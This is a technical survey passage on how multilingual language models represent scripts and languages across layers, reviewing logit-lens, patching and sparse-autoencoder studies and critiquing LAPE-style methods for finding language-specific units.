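Individual tokens become harder to identify as the model combines them into a word. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to identify, from a token's vector, that token and the ones before it. In the early layers of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of a multi-token word or name, but not at other tokens. If bytes behave the same way, a feature for the byte 9D will be easy to find in the first layers but much harder to find at the ends of words by layer 9, the later of the two layers the researchers compared to measure the drop. The information may still be present in a form that a linear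 probe cannot read.

Feucht and colleagues studied only English words. The one test in another script, by Kaplan and colleagues, was indirect. They gave Llama-2-7B new vocabulary entries for Arabic words that it normally reads in several tokens, each based on the word's rebuilt vector. When one of these words came next, the model ranked the new token first 40.2% of the time, compared with only 11.7% for entries made by averaging the word's pieces. The unmodified model predicted the word's ordinary first token 41.3% of the time. The rebuilt vector therefore worked much better than an average of its parts. But the researchers left out every word that no layer could reproduce, so the result does not show how often the model succeeds in rebuilding Arabic words.

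Neither study traced how models combine bytes into characters. The English words in one of Kaplan and colleagues' experiments had two to four tokens each, whereas GPT-2's tokenizer splits a Nepali word into almost eleven on average. A model may need more layers to rebuild a word from that many tokens, or may fail more often.

### What a space or punctuation token can hold

Through attention, the vector at a space can take in information from the preceding text. In models such as Llama, which add position information inside attention, two standalone space tokens start with identical vectors, even if one is in Hebrew text and the other in English. Any later difference between them must come from the text before them. A unit that fires only on spaces in Hebrew text is therefore responding to context, provided the token is only a space and not a space merged with the first byte of a letter.

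In principle, attention could add information about the script, language or topic of the preceding text to a token's vector. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) offers some support for this, having measured how well the preceding text could be reconstructed from individual vectors in OPT, Phi and Llama models. Reconstruction worked best from the vectors for determiners, prepositions and punctuation marks, and worst from those for nouns and adjectives. A good reconstruction of a Hebrew passage would have to be in Hebrew script, but the experiment scored the text as a whole and did not measure script or language separately.

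Stronger evidence comes from translation prompts. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) copied the vector at the final colon of one prompt into another prompt. Depending on the layer, this changed the language of the output, its content, or both. The colon has the same role in every prompt, so attention must have brought in the sentence's content. However, the model has to begin its answer at the colon, so an ordinary space in the middle of a Hebrew sentence may hold much less content.

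There is little direct evidence about such spaces. Bricken and colleagues found a Hebrew feature that fires on whitespace, but one example doesn't show how common this is. How common it is probably also depends on the tokenizer. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) partly attributes the importance of spaces in its model to cutting GPT-2's vocabulary from 50,000 tokens to 5,000, which left many spaces as separate tokens. To measure the effect in a given model, one could train a classifier to identify a passage's script from only the vectors at its free-standing spaces. The classifier should perform at chance on the embeddings, and the first layer where it does better is where script information reaches the spaces.

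Even a successful classifier would not show whether a signal at a space in Hebrew text describes the preceding text or predicts what comes next, because the words on both sides are Hebrew. A prompt that asks for an English translation of a Hebrew sentence separates the two possibilities where the answer begins, since the source sentence is Hebrew and the next word should be English.

### The logit lens and English in the middle layers

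Once a model has rebuilt words from their tokens, it could process them in a form specific to each language or in one shared across languages. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether the shared form is English. They studied the three sizes of Llama-2, whose training data was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese.

Their main tool was the logit lens. After the last layer, a model compares its final vector $h$ with a learned vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

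$$P(t) = \frac{e^{u_t \cdot h}}{\sum_s e^{u_s \cdot h}}.$$

Vectors have the same number of entries in every layer, so a researcher can apply this formula halfway through the model and see which token the model would predict if it stopped there.

In a toy example, $h$ has three numbers and the vocabulary has four tokens: "flower" (1, 1, 0), "water" (−1, 1, 0), and their Chinese equivalents, 花 (1, −1, 0) and 水 (−1, −1, 0). The first number distinguishes the concepts and the second distinguishes the languages. The third is 0 for every token, so the third number in $h$ doesn't affect any token's score and could hold the instruction to answer in Chinese.

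| Layer | $h$ | flower | 花 | water | 水 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (0, 0, 6) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Middle | (2, 0.5, 6) | 72% | 26% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Late | (2, −2, 6) | 2% | 96% | 0.03% | 2% |

In the middle layer, the lens shows "flower" even though the vector already contains the instruction to answer in Chinese. The lens cannot show that instruction until a later layer uses it to change the second number.

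Wendler and colleagues used prompts with one obvious next word. One type listed French words with their Chinese translations and ended just before the translation of "fleur". Others asked the model to repeat a word or fill in a blank. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the predictions in layers 1 to 40 were close to random. In layers 41 to 70, the correct word was more probable in English than in Chinese. The Chinese word became more probable in the last ten layers.

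The researchers proposed that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words of other languages. They rejected the explanation that the model translates into English and back, because most of each middle-layer vector lay in directions that barely affect token scores, like the third number in the toy case.

The method works best when a word is a single token, which limits what it can show about other scripts. The researchers chose Chinese words that all had their own token, but only 13% of the Russian words did. For the rest, they added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word, including the first byte of its first character. That byte is weak evidence because many characters share it. For example, 花 is one of 4,096 code points in the main Chinese block that begin with the byte E8, so probability on E8 could belong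 to any of them.

Tokenization may also make English look more important than it is. When the model only had to repeat a word, the probability of Chinese rose with that of English or before it, while English rose first when the word was German, French or Russian. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is shorter when a language has its own tokens. Their Estonian test in the smallest model counts against this explanation. Only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet Estonian overtook English in the middle layers on the repetition task, much as Chinese did.

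### Latent romanisation

A model about to write a Hindi word in Devanagari may first represent it in Latin letters, without going through English. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to Llama-2-7B as it translated "door" from French into Hindi. In layers 20 to 29, pieces of *darwaza*, the romanised form of the Hindi word, sometimes appeared before the Devanagari. The researchers call this latent romanisation.

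Researchers looked for romanised forms of words inside language models in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Georgian and Chinese. At each token of a word, they checked whether any piece of its romanised form had a probability above 0.1 in the last ten layers. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the share of cases where this happened in a given layer was between 0 and 0.01 at the word's first token, but reached as much as 0.2 at the last token in most of the languages. Chinese showed no such effect, which the researchers attribute to its writing system and the larger amount of Chinese training text.

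Even at its peak, the lens showed romanised pieces in only about a fifth of cases. Some of these may be accidental, because at a word's last token any ending of the romanised word counted as a match, even a single letter. Counting how often pieces of unrelated words pass the same threshold would show how much of the effect is chance. Matches on loanwords are also hard to interpret because the romanised form can be the same as the English word, as with बॉल, the Hindi borrowing of "ball", in one of the study's example prompts.

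Saji and colleagues also note that the lens is harder to read when a tokenizer splits characters into bytes. A Latin piece such as "aza" is easy to recognize, but the start of a Devanagari letter may appear only as the byte E0, which Thai and Tamil letters also start with. This could make the switch to native script look later than it is. It could also contribute to their finding that the answer appeared one or two layers earlier when the model translated into romanised Tamil or Malayalam than when it translated into native script.

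### Meaning and grammar shared across scripts

The logit lens shows only what a vector would predict. Researchers can test how the model uses the vector through activation patching, which means copying it from one run into another and observing the output. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) used this method to separate a word's meaning from its language, for example by copying vectors from a German-to-Italian prompt into a French-to-Chinese prompt. If the model then writes the first prompt's concept in the second prompt's language, the copied vectors carried the meaning but did not determine the output language.

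Saji and colleagues adapted the test to compare scripts. They took the vectors at the last token of a Hindi word from a Hindi-to-Italian prompt and copied them into a Malayalam-to-Italian prompt about a different word. They did this with the Hindi word in Devanagari and then in Latin letters, starting the replacement at different layers. The probability of the Hindi word's Italian translation followed almost the same curve in both cases, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) below 0.01. Averaging over several Indian languages gave the same result.

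In Gemma-2-9B, a word's meaning is thus about equally usable whichever script it came from. The vectors may still differ between scripts, since the test measures only the Italian output and would miss any trace of Devanagari that doesn't affect the choice of Italian word. So the result is compatible with the low overlap that Verma and colleagues found between units selected on native text and those selected on romanised text.

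Languages also share features for grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B and of Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. They trained a separate probe for each grammatical property, such as plural number, in each language. For each probe, they kept the 32 SAE features that they estimated contributed most to its decisions. These sets overlapped by up to 50% between languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

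When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that was in the top set for at least two languages, the average accuracy of the Llama probes fell to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%, so a small number of features accounted for most of the drop. But the two-language threshold is low, since a feature shared only by French and Spanish meets it. They also changed such features while the model was translating. This tests the model's output more directly, but the languages were English, French, German and Turkish, which all use Latin letters.

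Anthropic reported a similar result in 2025 for its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When its researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active. They led to a concept of largeness, which the model expressed in the language of the question. English, French and Chinese shared features of this kind, and sharing increased with model size. Of these three languages, only Chinese is written in a non-Latin script.

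### A causal map of the later layers

If the middle layers are largely shared, the output language must be determined somewhere in the model. Qian and Scherrer used patching to find where. They tested versions of Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B that had not been trained as chatbots.

Each test used one sentence and two translation directions, one the model handled well and one it handled badly. Hindi to English might be the good direction and Kashmiri to Chinese the bad one. The researchers copied the vector at the end of the good prompt into the bad run, one layer at a time and only for the first step of the answer. The copied vector could supply the language, the content or both. To separate these, they repeated the test with a vector from a successful run on a different sentence, and with the average over all successful runs. Neither contains the content of the sentence being translated,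 so any benefit must come from something other than that content.

In Gemma, copying had little effect before layer 15. When the good direction was into English, the output switched to English between layers 15 and 16, whichever sentence the vector came from. At layer 16, vectors from the right and wrong sentences both raised chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a correct translation, by 28.5 points. At layer 17, the vector from the right sentence gave a larger gain than the vector from the wrong one. A reading test with four answer options showed the same change more clearly. Copying from the same question in a language where the model had answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Vectors from other questions never did better than about chance.

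If models worked in English by translating each sentence in their middle layers, the English signal in those layers should depend on the sentence. At layer 16 it did not, which fits a general default towards English better than translation.

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Final language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 (47% of depth) | 17 (50%) | 24 (71%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 (56%) | 19 (59%) | 28 (88%) |
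| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 (41%) | 14 (44%) | 24 (75%) |

The order is the same in all three models, although in Llama the switch to English builds gradually over layers 10 to 13. The evidence for the last column is weaker. It comes from pairs of closely related target languages, and in Gemma the copied vector changed the language of at most 12% of outputs for Norwegian Nynorsk with Swedish and at most 8% for Ukrainian with Russian. Outputs switched more often between target languages in different scripts, at 44% from Khmer to Chinese and 42% from Khmer to Hindi. But Khmer and Chinese also differ far more as languages than Ukrainian and Russian do, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the vector carries script more readily than language.

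Logit lens results support the view that the output script emerges in late layers. When Gemma translated from English into Russian, Cyrillic tokens had a total probability of 5% to 10% up to layer 23, then 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. Letters that distinguish related languages, such as ä and ö for Swedish and Norwegian, also began to separate at layer 24. Signals for the output script and the output language therefore appear at about the same depth, so choosing a particular layer will not distinguish them.

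Qian and Scherrer chose sentences that the model translated badly, so its representation of the target language may have been unusually weak in these runs. They also changed only one token position, so where copying had no effect, the information could have been at other tokens.

The SAE results show that the most influential layer is not always the best place to find features. At layers 15 and 16 of Gemma, where the switch to English happens, the 50 top-ranked features captured only about half of the direction that separates successful from failing runs. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features captured more than 90% of the direction that separates related languages, yet changing the selected features at the last token did not change the output language. The SAEs for the other two models were much less accurate at the last token. For Llama, the relative reconstruction error ranged from 45% to 74%,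 so failing to find a language feature there is weak evidence that none exists.

### Choosing a layer

Which layer to examine depends on what the unit is supposed to respond to. The depths below are starting points, since the same processing step can happen several layers earlier or later in another model of similar size.

| Looking for | Where to start | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A particular byte or token | Embeddings and the first two or three layers | The signal may fade at the ends of words within the first third of the model |
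| The script or language of the text so far | From the first few layers to the middle, at spaces as well as letters | Little direct evidence, so several layers need checking |
| A meaning or grammatical property shared across languages | About halfway, at a word's last token | English may show up in the logit lens even when the text contains none |
| The script or language of the output | The last 30% of the layers, at the token just before the output | Script and language appear at similar depths |

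A common mistake is to search only one middle layer because a public SAE exists for it. A unit found there on Hindi text could represent the input, a concept shared across languages that appears more often in the Hindi sample, or the text the model is about to write. Prompts with different input and output scripts help distinguish these. If a unit fires at the end of a prompt that asks for a Hindi translation of an English sentence, but does not fire there when the same prompt asks for French, it more likely represents the output.

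Researchers can find where their own model changes script by using Qian and Scherrer's version of the logit lens, which adds up the probabilities of all tokens in a script at every layer. If the tokenizer splits characters, the total must include the fragments, but continuation bytes and some lead bytes do not identify a script on their own. MiniCPM5-2B reads Amharic mostly as single bytes, so the totals would miss most of the text unless the researcher also took the preceding bytes into account.

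## Searching for units that respond to one script or language

One layer of a large model can have tens of thousands of neurons, and an SAE can have more than a hundred thousand features, which is too many to inspect by hand. Researchers instead run text in several languages through the model, score each unit by how unevenly it responds across languages, and keep the units with the most extreme scores. The selection depends on the scoring formula, the cut-off, and the languages included. For example, if the only Devanagari text is in Hindi, a unit that responds to Devanagari can look the same as one that responds to Hindi.

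### Difference in mean activation

The simplest score compares averages. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* calls its version monolinguality. Let $\mu_s^L$ be the mean activation of feature $s$ over all tokens of the text in language $L$. With $K$ languages, the feature's monolinguality for $L$ is its mean in $L$ minus the average of its means in the other languages:

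$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \neq L}\mu_s^I.$$

The researchers computed this score from the first 100 sentences of their ten-language set and ranked each layer's features separately for each language. They treated the top-ranked features as language-specific, without setting a fixed cut-off. In most languages, the first feature scored far above the rest.

A feature can score high for one language and still respond to others. In layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, feature 13788 had a mean activation of 16.51 on Chinese, 4.69 on Japanese, 2.49 on Korean, 1.98 on Thai, 0.52 on Vietnamese, 0.18 on Arabic and zero on the other four languages. Subtracting the average over the nine languages besides Chinese, 1.10, gives the feature a monolinguality of 15.4 for Chinese, even though it responds to Japanese more than a quarter as strongly. Shared characters can't explain the whole pattern, because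 although Japanese shares many characters with Chinese, modern Korean text contains few of them and Thai has its own script.

Averaging over the other languages can hide a feature's strong response to one of them. Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 on Hindi, 9.5 on Marathi and zero on eight languages in other scripts. Its monolinguality for Hindi is 10 − 9.5/9, or 8.9, which suggests the feature is specific to Hindi. Subtracting the highest of the other means instead of their average gives 0.5, which shows that the feature barely distinguishes Hindi from Marathi.

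The score also depends on the scale of a feature's activations. A feature that averages 20 on Hindi and 10 on everything else scores 10. A feature that averages 5 on Hindi and zero on everything else scores only 5, although it is far more selective.

Some of the top-ranked features respond to more than script. The researchers had GPT-4o write short sentences ending in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. Gemma-2-2B's Spanish features were weakly active on French nouns alone and more active on the same nouns after Spanish words. French and Spanish both use Latin letters, so a feature that only detected Latin letters would not behave this way. But the test used only five sentences per language.

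### Language activation probability entropy

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a score that ignores how strongly a unit fires and counts only how often. For each language $k$, let $p_k$ be the share of tokens on which the unit's activation is above zero. Dividing each $p_k$ by their sum gives shares $p'_k$ that add up to 1. Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is the entropy of these shares over the $l$ languages compared:

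$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_{k=1}^{l} p'_k \ln p'_k.$$

The score is zero if a unit fires in only one language, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln l$, if the unit fires equally often in all $l$ languages. Raising $e$ to the power of the score converts it to an effective number of languages. For example, a unit that divides its firing equally between two languages scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and $e^{\ln 2}$ is 2.

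LAPE and monolinguality can give opposite results for the same unit. Suppose a unit fires on 90% of the tokens in every language, with a strength of 20 on Hindi and 1 on everything else. Its monolinguality for Hindi is 18 − 0.9, or 17.1. But its LAPE is the highest possible because it fires equally often in every language, so a LAPE search would discard it.

A neuron that fired only twice in the whole sample, both times on Hindi, would score zero, so a low score alone isn't enough for selection. Tang and colleagues took the neurons with the lowest 1% of scores and also required each to fire often in at least one language. They set the threshold for "often" at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 in the largest Llama-2 model. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applied LAPE to programming languages, warns that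 the results depend heavily on such thresholds. Its thresholds were 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B. Any of these thresholds would exclude a neuron that fires on 40% of Hindi tokens and on nothing else.

In the largest Llama-2, the method selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons. English had 836, and the other six languages each had about 5,000 to 6,200. Chinese and Japanese shared roughly a quarter of their neurons, which the researchers attribute to shared characters. This overlap is their only evidence about non-Latin scripts, because the other five languages (English, French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian) all use Latin letters.

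In the largest Llama-2, which has 80 layers, the second layer had about 7,000 selected neurons, each layer from 5 to 47 had only about 100, and each of the last four had more than 1,000. *Language Arithmetics* later applied LAPE to 21 languages, using 500 MB of web text for each, and found the neurons in different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, they clustered in layers 17 to 28, with only small peaks in the early layers. They were also concentrated in the deeper layers of the other models it tested, Mistral-Nemo and two sizes of Aya-Expanse. The two studies used different models, languages and texts, and we can't tell which of these caused the discrepancy. Like any unit in the late layers, a neuron selected there on Hindi text may represent the predicted output rather than the input.

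### Choosing the comparison set

Suppose a unit fires on 40% of Hindi tokens, 38% of Marathi tokens, 1% of Russian tokens and 1% of English tokens. Its LAPE depends on whether Marathi is in the comparison set:

| | Hindi | Marathi | Russian | English | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens on which the unit fires | 40% | 38% | 1% | 1% | |
| Share of firing, with Marathi | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.81 |
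| Share of firing, without Marathi | 0.952 | | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.22 |

The unit's firing is spread over the equivalent of 2.2 languages when Marathi is included and 1.3 when it is left out. Leaving out Marathi therefore makes the same Devanagari unit look like a Hindi unit.

Adding Marathi fixes only part of the problem. The next table shows three idealised units, each firing on 40% of the kind of token it responds to and on 1% of the rest.

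| Text | Devanagari unit | Hindi unit | Unit for Hindi in Devanagari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in Devanagari | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Marathi in Devanagari | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 1% | 40% | 1% |
| Russian | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| English | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **LAPE over all five texts** | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| **LAPE over Hindi in Devanagari, Russian and English** | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

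The three units behave identically on Hindi in Devanagari, Russian and English, so no formula can separate them with those texts alone. Adding Marathi separates the Devanagari unit from the other two, and adding Hindi in Latin letters separates the Hindi unit. A comparison set therefore needs, for every language named in a claim, at least one other language in the same script and at least one sample of the same language in a different script. Even then, the Devanagari unit and the Hindi unit have the same LAPE of 0.86, so a researcher has to check which texts made each unit fire. Verma and colleagues found low overlap between native and romanised text, which suggests that many units selected with LAPE belong in the first or last column.

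Testing a unit on one extra language per script is often not enough. Hindi and Marathi are related and share many words, so a unit that fires on both could be responding to vocabulary rather than to the Devanagari script. Cyrillic allows a stronger test because unrelated languages use it. A unit that fires on Russian and Bulgarian may be responding to something Slavic, but if it also fires on Kazakh, a Turkic language, Cyrillic is the better explanation. Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin, so it can be used to change the script while keeping the language the same.

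The number of languages per script also affects which units a search can find. A unit that fires equally on ten languages written in Latin letters has a LAPE of $\ln 10$, or 2.30, so a search for low scores will miss it. An equally precise detector of Thai letters scores close to zero if Thai is the only language written in its script. The search would then find a Thai-specific unit and no Latin-specific unit, even if the model treated the two scripts the same way.

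This imbalance may explain part of what *Language Arithmetics* found. In Llama-3.1-8B, Tibetan, Hindi and Chinese had more language-specific neurons than languages in Latin script, and shared few neurons with them. The paper suggests that complex writing systems need dedicated neurons. But Tibetan and Chinese were the only Sino-Tibetan languages in the study, so Tibetan was probably the only language written in Tibetan script, and any neuron for Tibetan letters would count as specific to Tibetan. Tibetan had 1,492 language-specific neurons. Swedish had about 380, judging by the 290 it shared with Danish, which were about three quarters of each language's total. However, the Swedish count could not include neurons that responded to Latin letters in general.

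One remedy is to compute the score in two steps, first across scripts and then across the languages within a script. The unit in the first table averages 39% for Devanagari and 1% each for Cyrillic and Latin, so its entropy across the three scripts is a low 0.23. Within Devanagari, the unit fires almost equally on Hindi and Marathi, and the entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two languages. Together, the scores indicate that the unit is selective for Devanagari but does not distinguish between the two languages. Adding Nepali would hardly change the first score if the unit fires on Nepali too.

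### SAE-LAPE and the effect of its filters

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) applied the same entropy formula to SAE features, a method they call SAE-LAPE. They could not reuse the neuron threshold, the 95th percentile of activation probabilities, because SAE features are active so rarely that this percentile was 0.0007, which would exclude almost nothing.

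They replaced it with a filter and an assignment rule. To pass the filter, a feature must be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in at least one language. The rule then assigns the feature to every language where its activation probability is at least half its highest value. Features assigned to exactly one language count as language-specific.

The rule would assign the unit from the first table to both Hindi and Marathi, since 38% is more than half of 40%. The unit would therefore not be listed as language-specific. Without Marathi, it would count as specific to Hindi. This could have happened in the study, where Hindi was the only one of the 15 languages written in Devanagari. Thai and Korean were also the only languages in their scripts. Only Bulgarian and Russian shared Cyrillic, and Chinese and Japanese shared some characters. The rule is also loose, since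 a feature that fires on 40% of Hindi tokens and 19% of Marathi tokens would still count as specific to Hindi.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the method selected 540 of about two million features, mostly in the middle to late layers. Another 503 features belonged to more than one language. Those shared by two to eight languages were also mostly in the middle to late layers, while those shared by nine or more were mostly in the early to middle layers.

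The 98% requirement probably favours frequent surface cues, though this is an inference from how the filter works, not a finding of the study. The examples averaged about 40 tokens. If a feature fires independently on a share $q$ of tokens, the chance that it fires at least once in an example is $1-(1-q)^{40}$, which reaches 98% when $q$ is about 9%. For a 15-token sentence, $q$ would have to be about 23%. A feature for Devanagari letters or vowel signs would pass easily because nearly every Hindi token contains one. A feature for था, the Hindi word for "was", would fail because many sentences aren't in the past tense. Yet it would be better evidence of Hindi, since Marathi and Nepali share the script but use different words for "was".

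So when the selected features fire throughout a text, that is partly because of how they were selected. The selection criterion also makes some of their automatic labels suspect. For example, Andrylie and colleagues describe a Hindi feature in layer 10 as recognising Pakistan. But to be selected, it must have fired on more than a tenth of all Hindi tokens, far more than could plausibly refer to Pakistan. The label is based on the feature's strongest activations, so it can at most describe when the feature fires most strongly.

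The SAE's training text also matters. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was 74% English, and the rest was German, Spanish, French and Italian. These five languages had fewer language-specific features than the other ten. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that English features may be finer-grained as a result, and so may not always fire often enough to pass the filter. If so, a language that was rare in the training text would have a few broad features that fire on almost any text in that language, and these would pass the filter. The number of features per language is therefore a poor measure of how much of the model is devoted to it.

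### What language identification shows

If the selected features are specific to languages, the ones that fire on a new text should indicate its language. Andrylie and colleagues counted how often each language's features fired on a text and chose the language with the highest count. They tested this on WiLI-2018, a collection of short passages labelled by language, and describe the results as comparable to those of fastText, a widely used program for text classification.

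The features from Llama-3.2-1B did slightly worse than fastText. Those from Gemma-2-2B identified the language of 92.4% of the passages correctly, compared with 98.3% for fastText. The table gives F1 scores for Gemma-2-2B. F1 is high only if the method finds most of a language's passages and seldom assigns other passages to it.

| Language | Does another of the 15 languages use its script? | SAE features | fastText |
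|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | no | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Korean | no | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | no | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Russian | yes | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Bulgarian | yes | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| Spanish | yes | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Turkish | yes | 0.861 | 0.994 |
| Italian | yes | 0.736 | 0.981 |
| English | yes | 0.177 | 0.918 |

The scores for Thai, Korean and Hindi don't show whether the features detect a language or a script, because looking up each character's Unicode block would also distinguish these three from the other languages. But the features separate Russian from Bulgarian, which are both written in Cyrillic, so at least some features must respond to something more specific than the script. They might still be responding to individual letters, since Russian uses ы and э and Bulgarian doesn't.

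Nearly all of the gap in accuracy comes from English. In Gemma-2-2B, the method identified only 9.8% of the English passages, but it averaged 98.3% on the other 14 languages, about the same as fastText. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, it identified none of the English passages. English had the fewest language-specific features in both models, and a language with few features rarely gets the highest count. Correcting for the number of features per language might remove much of this error.

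The method showed the same bias in Llama-3.2-1B when it classified a German test sentence as Russian. The sentence is about a Russian chess player and gives her name in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Russian had 26 features in this model and German had 13, which may have contributed to the error. The same procedure selected two features and assigned both to Russian, although they behaved differently. Feature 121507 in layer 6 fired on pieces of the name in Cyrillic. Feature 56594 in layer 10 fired on the name in both scripts, so it cannot be a Cyrillic detector and may respond to Russian names.

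Identification accuracy measures the features as a group, so it can't establish what any one of them detects. It would remain high even if some responded to letters, others to names and others to common words. All three studies that introduced or adapted these scores found that suppressing the selected units mostly harms performance in the language they were selected for, but this doesn't establish what each unit detects either.

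### Tiny Aya and the base-rate problem

Tiny Aya is an open model with 3.35 billion parameters that the research group Cohere Labs built for more than 70 languages. It has one version balanced across languages and three adapted to different regions. For *Inside Tiny Aya* (2026), independent researcher Farseen Shaikh and two teammates trained a separate SAE with 16,384 features on layer 28 of 36 in each version. They measured how often each feature fired on about 1,000 parallel sentences in each of 61 languages.

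The study counts a feature as language-specific if at least 60% of its firing is in one language, and as script-specific if at least 50% is in one script. A feature is universal if its firing is spread widely across scripts, with an entropy of at least 0.70. The balanced version had the following features:

| Type | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 12,504 | 76% |
| Mixed | 2,640 | 16% |
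| Script-specific | 975 | 6% |
| Language-specific | 226 | 1.4% |

The three regional versions had similar numbers of language-specific features (197 to 233). This could mean that regional training redistributes existing features instead of creating new ones. But the four SAEs were trained separately, so feature 15 in one does not correspond to feature 15 in another, and the paper does not treat the similar counts as proof.

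The figure of 226 is a corrected count. The first count was 941 features, of which 752 (80%) appeared to be specific to Irish because Irish activates far more features than other languages do. An average Irish token activates about 645 features, compared with 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati. Irish therefore accounts for a large share of almost any feature's activations, even if the feature has nothing to do with Irish.

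A toy example illustrates the correction. A feature that fires on each of three languages exactly in proportion to that language's overall activity has no preference for any of them.

| | Irish | English | Gujarati |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features active per token | 645 | 143 | 90 |
| Share of tokens on which the toy feature fires | 6.45% | 1.43% | 0.90% |
| Share of the feature's firing, uncorrected | 73% | 16% | 10% |
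| Share of the feature's firing, corrected | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The correction first scales each language's firing so that all languages have the same total. Without the correction, the feature passes the 60% threshold and counts as specific to Irish. The correction reduced the number of Irish features from 752 to 93, but Irish still had 41% of the 226 features that remained. Irish and Welsh together had 52%, and 40 of the 61 languages had one feature or none.

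LAPE does not remove this bias. It uses the share of tokens on which a unit fires, which corrects for differences in the amount of text per language, but not for a language that makes most units fire more often. Applied to the second row of the table, it would also give Irish 73%. The SAE that Andrylie and colleagues used for Llama-3.2-1B keeps at most 32 active features per token, so no language could activate hundreds on a single token, but the SAEs for Gemma and Tiny Aya have no such limit. Without a correction, a search in these SAEs will tend to miss units for languages with little activity. In Tiny Aya, the four languages with the least activity were Gujarati, Marathi, Hindi and Nepali.

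These rankings depend on the unit of text. Per token, Gujarati has the lowest count of all 61 languages, at about 90. Per character, it moves to around the middle, at about 74, well above European languages at about 30. Irish stays high at about 223. The two measures differ by the number of tokens per character:

$$\frac{\text{active features}}{\text{character}} = \frac{\text{active features}}{\text{token}} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{character}}.$$

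The Gujarati figures imply about 0.8 tokens per character, so the tokenizer is splitting Gujarati into very short pieces. Each token activates few features, but the same stretch of text contains many more tokens. Counting per token favours languages with long tokens if longer tokens activate more features, and counting per character treats a Gujarati vowel sign as equal to a Chinese character that may be a whole word. The sentences in this study are translations of one another, so comparing activations per sentence would be fairer.

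Shaikh argues that tokenization does not explain most of the differences between languages. Even without Irish and Welsh, the number of active features per token ranges from 90 for Gujarati to about 218 for Yoruba and Malagasy. Across the 61 languages, this number has only a weak negative correlation (−0.16) with how finely the tokenizer splits the text. The correlation rules out the simple explanation that finer splitting activates more features per token. Finer splitting could still reduce the number in some scripts, since Indian languages have both the shortest pieces and the fewest active features. Shaikh also acknowledges that tokenization may play some part in the Irish result.

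The division into types is provisional for other reasons. The researchers examined a single layer with one SAE size and one random seed, and did not vary the thresholds. Each SAE averaged 64 active features per token during training but about 140 in use, so some weakly active features may have fired widely enough to count as universal. The researchers are more confident that most features are shared than they are in the exact figure of 76%. The SAEs' training text also lacked six African languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Zulu. All the sentences came from one parallel collection, so the same names and technical terms appear in every language.

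Two of the features that the researchers checked by hand show why the comparison languages matter. Feature 2529 responds to Nepali verb endings. It prefers Nepali to Hindi and Marathi, which were also among the 61 languages and are also written in Devanagari, so it can't be responding to the script in general. Feature 15 fires on nearly all Thai text. The study classes it as a detector of Thai script, but it could equally detect the Thai language, since no other language in the set uses that script.

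The researchers also tested whether Thai features reflect how well the model writes Thai. They prompted the balanced version 30 times in Thai and had another language model rate the answers. In one answer, the model described Ayutthaya, a former capital of Thailand, as an Indian television actress. The Thai features' activity had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.05), although 30 answers are too few to rule out a modest relationship. The features fired as strongly on fluent nonsense as on good answers, and their activity dropped only in the one answer where the model switched to another language.

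## Checking on which tokens a candidate feature fires

Selection scores such as LAPE measure how a feature's firing is spread over languages, not which tokens it fires on. Such a score doesn't distinguish between two features that each fire on a tenth of all Hindi tokens, even if one fires on vowel signs and the other on the spaces between words. That requires looking at individual tokens, and Bricken and colleagues' check of their Arabic-script feature is a good example of how to do it.

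### The audit of an Arabic-script feature

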